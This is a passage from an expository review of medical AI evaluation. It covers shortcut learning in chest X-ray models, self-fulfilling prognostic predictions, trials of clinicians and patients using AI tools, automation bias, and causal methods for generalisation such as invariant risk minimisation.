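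A fall in AUC doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than those of ordinary patients, some of whom test positive but have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the gap in AUC remained.

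They also intervened on the images, much as other researchers edited the activations of the Othello network. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative patient's predicted chance of having COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only a handful of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches raised it more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also made the network more likely to predict the disease, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

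The networks did learn something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the lungs in ways that radiologists would recognise, but it also changed the markers and the edges. Even the score of 0.76 on outside data may overstate what the detectors had learned about lungs. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, for instance, so if more men than women in both datasets had COVID-19, a network could use sex as a clue and pass external validation.

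These detectors probably did little harm. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave says that doctors likely used them rarely or never, since a laboratory test was the normal way to diagnose COVID-19. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

The way people collect images affects which shortcuts a network can learn from them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, differed in sharpness and contrast. It found no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though these could still have contained other kinds of shortcuts.

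### Current X-ray models

Researchers have known about these problems for years, but some still test models in ways that cannot detect them. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues trained a network to focus more on the lungs than on the surrounding image. This improved its score, but they trained and tested it on one database of X-rays pooled from many hospitals, so the improvement doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital outside that database. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a COVID-19 model at a separate hospital, but acknowledges that the study did not check whether the model relied on markers or image borders and could not fully exclude confounding.

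Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about current models in *RoentMod*. They used an image generator to add a single abnormality to real X-rays that had none, then compared a model's predictions before and after. Adding fluid in the lungs should lead a model to report it, but the model's estimate for an unrelated condition such as a hernia should stay about the same.

In all four existing models that Cooke and colleagues tested, adding one abnormality changed the predictions for all the others. Two of the four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. One of these, Ark+, relied on shortcuts the least of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the tested conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers think the models have learned that people with one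 serious abnormality tend to have others.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The generator sometimes added features the researchers had not requested. For most conditions, 35% to 50% of the images showed an unrequested enlarged heart, so a model that reported one was correct. A percentile also shows only how a prediction ranks among others, so a large rise may not change a negative diagnosis to a positive one. But radiologists found that most of the images contained no medically unrelated additions, so the generator's mistakes can't easily explain why fluid affected the predictions for hernias.

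A model like this can still have excellent scores. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, Ark+ had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 for each of the six conditions. Sick people tend to have several conditions at once, so the association helps with prediction at almost any hospital. It is less helpful to a doctor who can already see the lung mass and wants to know whether the patient also has pneumonia. The doctor may take a high pneumonia score as new evidence when it mostly reflects the mass.

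Models do not always perform much worse at new hospitals. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) trained several modern networks on one large collection of X-rays and tested them on two others. Their AUCs fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. This is consistent with the older results, in which the worst losses came from training on pooled sources with very different disease rates. Together with the findings about Ark+, these small drops suggest that testing a current model at a new hospital may be a weak way to detect shortcuts, because many of the remaining shortcuts work there too.

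### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a model that doesn't rely on shortcuts can harm patients once doctors act on its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most. Without treatment they die earlier, which makes the model look accurate.

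Some invented numbers show how this affects the AUC. Groups A and B have 100 patients each:

| | Survive with treatment | Survive without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 20 |

A hospital at first treats all 200 of its patients, 100 each in groups A and B, and 110 survive. A model trained on these records predicts a 60% chance of survival for group A and 50% for group B. Because treatment is scarce or unpleasant, the hospital stops treating group B, which has the worse outlook. Without treatment, 20 people in group B survive instead of 50.

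Calculating the AUC involves pairing every survivor with every patient who died. The model gets a pair right if the survivor is in group A and the other patient is in group B. If both patients are in the same group, the model gives them the same score, and the pair counts as half right.

| Pairs | Everyone treated | Only group A treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor in A, death in B (right) | 60 × 50 = 3,000 | 60 × 80 = 4,800 |
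| Both in A (tie) | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 60 × 40 = 2,400 |
| Both in B (tie) | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 20 × 80 = 1,600 |
| Survivor in B, death in A (wrong) | 50 × 40 = 2,000 | 20 × 40 = 800 |
| All pairs | 9,900 | 9,600 |

Everyone treated: AUC = (3,000 + ½ × 4,900) / 9,900 ≈ 0.55

Only group A treated: AUC = (4,800 + ½ × 4,000) / 9,600 ≈ 0.71

The model has not changed and ranks the patients as before. Its AUC rose because the hospital's decision widened the gap between the groups. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

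A model's measured performance can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose the hospital had originally treated nobody, and 50 patients in group A and 20 in group B survived. A model that ranked group A as more likely to survive than group B would have an AUC of about 0.66. If the hospital used the model to identify group B as being at highest risk and treated them, 50 patients would survive in each group. Using the model would have saved 30 lives, but its AUC would have fallen to 0.5, the same as guessing. A hospital might then withdraw it for poor performance.

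van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that harmful predictions of this kind can occur without any unusual features. Their result covers two groups of patients at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If a treatment helps both groups and the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. Whether patients are better or worse off depends on what the hospital did before. If it had treated everyone, the group with the worse outlook has lost a treatment that worked. If it had treated no one, the group with the better outlook has gained one. Real hospitals have more kinds of patients and less uniform policies, so the proof doesn't establish how often the harm occurs. But doctors do use some predictions in this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that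 doctors expect to be futile.

Another common check is calibration, which tests whether predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. This check would catch the problem in the example, where the model predicted that 50% of group B would survive and only 20% did. But a beneficial model fails it too, because patients who get a useful treatment because of the model do better than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after a hospital starts using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

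Many American hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* that independent researchers found it missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. They blame its training data, which relied on billing codes instead of clinical signs of when sepsis began. That may well be the main reason, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such results can have another cause. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, an evaluation may count the alarm as false, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a useless alarm from one that prevented the illness.

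Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that in 2025, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focused mainly on predictive performance. They argue for trials that compare patients' outcomes when caregivers have access to a model and when they don't.

### Predicting and deciding

The asthma rule, the COVID-19 detectors and the radiotherapy model failed for different reasons, and testing a model at a new hospital would reveal some of these failures better than others.

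| What goes wrong | Example | What a test at a new hospital would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut breaks in a new place | COVID-19 detectors that used left and right markers | A large drop in AUC |
| People read a true association as advice | Lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma | Little or no drop, if doctors there also give these patients intensive care |
| A prediction changes the outcome it predicts | Withdrawing treatment from group B | Nothing, unless doctors there act on the predictions |

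Collecting more varied data can help with shortcuts, because a marker that predicts COVID-19 in one collection won't predict it in most others. But it would not have corrected the asthma rule. If hospitals everywhere send asthma patients to intensive care, records from a thousand hospitals will only give a more precise estimate of these patients' low death rate. The commercial algorithm had a different fault, because its developers chose to predict cost instead of need.

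Deciding whom to treat requires two predictions for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. In the example with groups A and B, treatment saves 10 patients in group A and 30 in group B. If the hospital could treat only 100 people, it should choose group B, and 100 of the 200 patients would survive. If it followed the model's ranking and chose group A, 80 would survive. Always treating the patients at highest risk would also be a mistake, because treatment may not save some of them. The hospital's original records could not show which group benefited more from treatment, because every patient in them had been treated.

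Prediction alone is enough when conditions stay stable and no decision based on the prediction alters the outcome. A hospital that forecasts next week's pneumonia admissions to schedule nurses can rely on an association without knowing why people catch pneumonia, because the schedule won't affect how many people fall ill. The forecast will fail, however, if a new virus arrives.

Diagnosis is similar. Reading an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia at that moment, so a diagnostic model can be right without any information about treatments. But it still needs clues that stay reliable in the place and at the stage of care where doctors use it, and the markers and chest tubes don't meet that requirement.

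A prediction can also guide treatment when the treatment's effect is known from another source. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high risk of heart disease because they expect the drugs to help almost everyone, and to help those at high risk most. Randomised trials can measure the drugs' effect, so the model only has to estimate the risk. Its developers still have to know who was already taking the drugs when the records were made. Otherwise the model may assign a low risk to people whose treatment is working, and a doctor who stops their treatment because of that prediction will repeat the mistake from the asthma example.

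## Trials of people who rely on AI help

Most medical AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. If that person catches the system's mistakes, it may not matter much whether the system understands cause and effect. Researchers can test this by giving some people the system's help, withholding it from others and comparing the results.

These trials rarely isolate mistakes about causes. Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool whether to continue a patient's treatment. The tool might misread a scan, use the wrong figure for a safe dose, or lack information about a symptom the doctor never mentioned. Or it might have the right facts but make a causal error, recommending that the treatment stop because treated patients die more often, even though they were sicker to begin with. Any of these mistakes could lead to the same bad decision, so counting bad decisions does not show which kind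 of mistake caused them.

### Chatbots for people with symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. These doctors agreed on the best response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

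The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person did at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
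| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. The people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

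The table shows that the models' advantage disappeared in two steps. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. Participants then left the relevant conditions out of many of their answers, which lowered the figure by at least another 34 points. Part of that second drop may reflect the scoring, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count and participants listed fewer conditions than the models (1.33 on average, against 2.21). But participants were also bad at choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, slightly more than the 34.0% of conditions the models mentioned.

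Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be responsible. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

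Most of these failures are errors of communication, so the trial is not direct evidence that the models lacked causal understanding. The contradictory advice about the haemorrhage could have come from a mistake about causes or from sensitivity to small changes in wording. Choosing a response is closer to a causal question, since it depends on what will happen to the patient with and without care, and the models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time on average. But a model that correctly predicts the effects of a haemorrhage might still lack information about which British health service should deal with it.

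The participants took part between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. In their data, a model's test scores did not reliably predict how well people did when using it. For some scenarios, a model answered over 80% of related medical exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Tests with language models acting as patients did not predict people's performance either, because the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

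### A diagnosis system that asks its own questions

Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis, so it does not depend on anyone volunteering the right information. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials were correct on 36.1%, and *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports 22% for physicians without them. On 325 cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

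These percentages measure how often a system working alone reaches the diagnosis in the case file. The tests didn't require a doctor to decide whether to believe the system or a patient to describe symptoms. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), a second AI agent answered the system's questions from existing records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when a record contained no answer, this agent could supply one that nobody had observed in the patient. The communication failures in the British trial were therefore very unlikely in these tests.

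The physicians were also at a disadvantage. Inc. Russia notes that cases this difficult normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, who did not take part. It also reports that GPT-5, the language model inside MAI-DxO, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short, simple prompt, so most of the ability came from the language model rather than Microsoft's additions.

The answer key for the emergency cases may contain errors. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records in the dataset and corrected 13 of the diagnoses. If the remaining diagnoses were wrong at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82%, though the reviewed records may not be typical.

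Diagnosis requires working backwards from symptoms to their cause, and MAI-DxO is evidently good at it. But ordering a test differs from running an experiment on a hidden system, because a blood test reveals something about a disease without changing it. An AI can therefore choose tests well by knowing which results go with which diseases. To choose a treatment, it would also have to predict what the treatment will do. Libnanews notes that the study did not assess treatment safety or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

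### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Researchers in Kenya have measured what happens when clinicians use an AI tool with real patients. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and checked the clinician's notes in the background. A green signal meant no concerns, and a yellow one marked a comment the clinician might want to read. A red one interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then ignore the advice.

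*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

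The raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The ratings were also subjective, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. When called eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients who had seen a clinician with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

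*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the AI decision support tool improves patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

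After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The estimate probably changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the figures were 90 and 585. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so it included 1, which would mean no effect. The tool might prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

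Agweyu and colleagues again found better notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. Better notes may eventually improve patients' health, but two weeks may be too short to see this, and few treatments failed in either group. Until a larger trial finds a benefit to patients, the quality of notes is only a stand-in for health, much as the American algorithm that chose patients for extra care used cost as a stand-in for need.

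A panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, clinicians in these clinics evidently ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Korom and colleagues had seen something similar in the first weeks of their study, when clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Coaching and feedback on each clinician's record then cut the share of visits with uncorrected problems from 35–40% to 20%.

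Many of the tool's alerts concern omissions or departures from guidelines, such as missing vital signs or an unnecessary antibiotic. Catching these takes knowledge of facts and rules, so the Kenyan results are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o could work out the effect of a treatment the guidelines do not cover. The results do show that researchers can measure the effect of giving clinicians a tool without knowing how the tool reasons, because randomising access to it is itself an intervention.

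### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. To study how people respond to bad advice, researchers usually have to supply it themselves.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

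| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without one. Wrong suggestions were also very common (30% of the last 40), and a radiologist who used such a product for long might stop trusting it. The errors were in reading images, so they were errors of perception.

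Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

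The adjusted difference of 14 percentage points is an average over all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without advice than with advice that was wrong half the time. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the results measure how doctors respond to a wrong conclusion but not how often or why a model reaches one.

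An American study tested whether explanations protect people from a misleading model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. Without AI, the clinicians were about 73% accurate. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also gave an explanation. A model deliberately given a systematic bias lowered accuracy significantly, even when clinicians could see the explanations. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

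Of these experiments, Jabbour's most resembles the case of X-ray networks that learn shortcuts from hospital data, because a biased model is wrong in the same way each time. But the clinicians were diagnosing patients, not predicting what a treatment would do, so their mistakes were not necessarily about cause and effect.

Doctors do not always copy what an AI system tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two kinds of notes apart did little better than guessing. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because the researchers did not look specifically at what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

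People can also err by rejecting correct advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the people who had its help. In the Kenyan, Pakistani and American studies, some people relied on the system too little and others too much, so a person in charge may still accept the system's errors or reject its correct answers.

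### Losing the skill to check

People who work with AI for a long time may also become worse at working without it. In late 2021, four centres in Poland began routinely using AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* reports a comparison of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after this change. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

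A before-and-after comparison shows only an association, because other things may have changed at the same time. For example, busier clinics or healthier patients could also lower the rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. The researchers acknowledge the same limitation, according to Scimex. To establish the cause, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

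Scimex notes that numerous trials have found that AI helps doctors find more polyps. If the loss of skill is real, patients could still benefit overall as long as the AI is working, but doctors would be less able to notice what it misses. Finding a polyp is a matter of perception, so a study of polyps cannot show whether doctors who rely on AI advice also get worse at reasoning about treatments.

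### Describing images to people who cannot see them

Blind people use AI to read labels, recognise objects and describe photographs. They have good reason to rely on it and often cannot check its answers directly. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D-modelling tools for blind and low-vision people, summarises research showing that they develop various strategies for checking AI descriptions but still find errors hard to detect. Some also come to see the AI as more authoritative than it is. Explanations given as a coloured map of the image are also inaccessible to blind users.

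How well blind and low-vision people can check an AI's answers depends on their other senses. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used a prototype to identify groceries such as canned foods, soda and bags of crisps. They noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, perhaps because many of the items had similar shapes and sizes. Touch can reveal that a supposed can of soup is a bag of crisps, but not that it is a can of beans. Many available tools also don't give confidence levels or alternative descriptions.

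*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested showing blind and low-vision users how descriptions of the same image differed, to reveal possible errors. This made users more sceptical of them. If one description says a bottle contains shampoo and another says conditioner, at least one must be wrong, and the user knows to check. In important situations, many people already ask a sighted person.

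A system that describes an image wrongly has made an error of perception or, if it misidentifies a product shown clearly, perhaps an error of fact. Neither shows that it misunderstands causes. Image-description tools can still be very useful, because the alternative is often to wait for help from a sighted person, and users soon discover many of the mistakes, such as when they open a can expecting soup and find beans.

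### Why causal errors are hard to catch

A helper is most useful when its errors are easy to see or differ from the user's. If a doctor would answer 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI tool would answer 900, how many they could get right together depends on whether they get the same questions wrong.

| | Their errors are independent | The doctor also makes all of the tool's errors |
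|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 800 |
| Only the tool right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the doctor right | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |

If the doctor's and the tool's errors are independent, a doctor who correctly settled every disagreement would get 980 answers right. If the doctor makes all of the tool's errors too, the maximum is 900, which the tool could achieve alone. This overlap also raises the error rate when they agree, from about 3% (20 of 740) to 11% (100 of 900).

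Independent errors help only if the doctor can tell which answer is right. The physicians in Pakistan could have checked the recommendations against the cases to find out, but many evidently did not. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

Causal errors may be especially hard to detect. At the hospital where doctors had treated mainly the severely ill, an AI tool that ignored severity would advise against the treatment. A doctor who checked the overall death rates would find that they supported this advice, and every number and calculation in the tool's explanation could be correct. Comparing several answers, as blind users can with image descriptions, would not help if every answer ignored severity.

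Confident language makes this worse. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 professionals, 17 of whom worried about AI being confidently wrong. One surgeon said that junior doctors' mistakes are usually detectable, for instance from uncertainty in their voices, but that junior doctors may not feel able to question a confident AI. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the results from Pakistan.

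The outcome may not reveal a causal error either. In the radiotherapy example, the deaths of untreated patients made the harmful model look accurate. By contrast, a later scan or operation can show that an X-ray was misread.

None of these trials directly compared how well people catch causal errors with how well they catch other errors, so the idea that causal errors are harder to catch is inferred from how they arise. A trial could test it using the hospital's table. One group of clinicians would get advice to stop the treatment because the tool had swapped two numbers, and a second group would get the same advice because the tool had ignored severity. If causal errors are harder to catch, a larger share of the second group should accept the advice.

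A person with causal knowledge that the system lacks can catch a causal error, as doctors did with the asthma rule. To correct the tool in the hospital example, a doctor would need to know how her colleagues chose which patients to treat.

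## How well the remedies work

Relying on doctors to notice causal errors is a weak safeguard, so researchers have tried to prevent these errors or find them before a system affects anyone. Some build causal structure into prediction models. Others edit images to check whether a model relies on shortcuts, train language models on simulated causal problems, or test what happens when people use a system.

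### Learning only what stays the same

Suppose an engineer wants to predict how hot a machine is from its running speed and a thermometer reading. Speed affects heat, and heat affects the reading:

heat = speed + noise

reading = heat + noise

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through a system with this structure. In one setting, which we can call factory 1, the speed and the first noise term each have a variance of 10. In factory 2 they have a variance of 20. The thermometer's noise has a variance of 1 in both. The most accurate rules are

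Factory 1: heat ≈ 0.09 × speed + 0.91 × reading

Factory 2: heat ≈ 0.05 × speed + 0.95 × reading

The best weights differ between the two factories, which suggests the rule may fail in a third. A rule that uses speed alone is the same in both.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a way of describing the data that makes one prediction rule the best in every setting. The practical version chooses the rule f that minimises

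Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope_e)² ]

Here R_e(f) is the rule's average error in setting e. The slope is how fast that error changes when one scales all the predictions slightly up or down. If scaling would reduce the error in one factory, the rule is not the best one for that factory, and the penalty grows. λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy. With a large enough λ, the only useful rule left in the example is the one that ignores the thermometer.

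Gaining that stability raises the average squared error in factory 1 from 0.91 to 10. The engineer benefits only if the thermometer breaks. The first rule could then be wrong by any amount, while the second rule's error would not change.

Arjovsky and colleagues also considered photographs. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Ordinary training pools the pictures and loses this clue. If the figure were 90% in both countries, the clue would be missing, and invariant risk minimisation could not use it to rule out grass. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that a rule that is stable across whole populations may not look stable in the limited samples a developer has.

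Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, soon tested it more broadly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection contains several settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the network has to classify images from a setting it has not seen. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that careful ordinary training worked as well as the best specialised methods.

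On four of the collections, ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used larger networks than most earlier studies, so this comparison is less fair than their main one, which gave every method the same advantages.

They also found that many earlier studies had not explained how they chose settings such as λ. These settings are hard to choose well for a new hospital without data from that hospital, and a researcher who uses the test data to choose them may overstate how well the method works. DomainBed is not an ideal test of invariant risk minimisation, because in six of its seven collections, changing the environment alters how the pictures look but probably not how their content relates to the right label.

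### Causes or every available feature

Tables of data about people allow a more direct test, because researchers can sort the features into causes and non-causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* One task was to predict who has diabetes. They counted four of the 25 features as clear causes, including education and past smoking. A broader set of 17 also included possible causes such as obesity, which insulin treatment can worsen. They classed six features, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

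In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature predicted best, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new settings. Models that used only clear causes often did little more than give everyone the most common answer. In all five tasks that had features caused by the outcome, adding these to the causes improved predictions in new settings. On eight tasks, invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, which need data from several settings, did no better than ordinary models trained on a broader set of causes.

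The sets of clear causes were small, and leaving out real causes would weaken any model. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, studied the same three kinds of feature set. Reddy and colleagues later presented these accuracies in new settings:

| Method | Clear causes | Possible causes added | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
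| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the first two methods, nearly all the improvement came from adding possible causes. Adding the remaining features made little difference and slightly lowered the neural network's accuracy. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using only a few causes considered certain than against using causes in general.

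Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose frequency differs between settings. Suppose a model predicts lung disease without any record of who smokes. Stained fingers are a sign of smoking, so they help the model adjust to a region with more smokers, even though they don't cause lung disease. A developer who removed them for that reason would make the model worse.

Causal knowledge should help more when the new setting is very different. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, prove a version of this for models that predict with weighted sums. They give the example of moving a skin cancer model to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different there, and nobody knows whether a second one does. That leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of cancer and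 one that also uses the second symptom. A few patients from the new population whose diagnosis is known can settle the choice, if one candidate is clearly worse. Up to a constant, choosing among k candidates takes

number of patients ≈ log(k) / (gap in error between the candidates)

Halving the gap doubles the number of patients needed. With too few patients, no method can reliably benefit from knowing the candidates. Large changes tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

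Some studies do report gains. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph as a loose guide for constructing features. Under artificial changes to the data, it lost only a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. Those changes were designed to leave the causes of the outcome intact, which favours a causal method. But the system also kept 91% to 95% of its performance on real survey data from other American states and a later year. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy on unfamiliar data for a model that uses only causes, but notes that other variables may contain information the causes miss.

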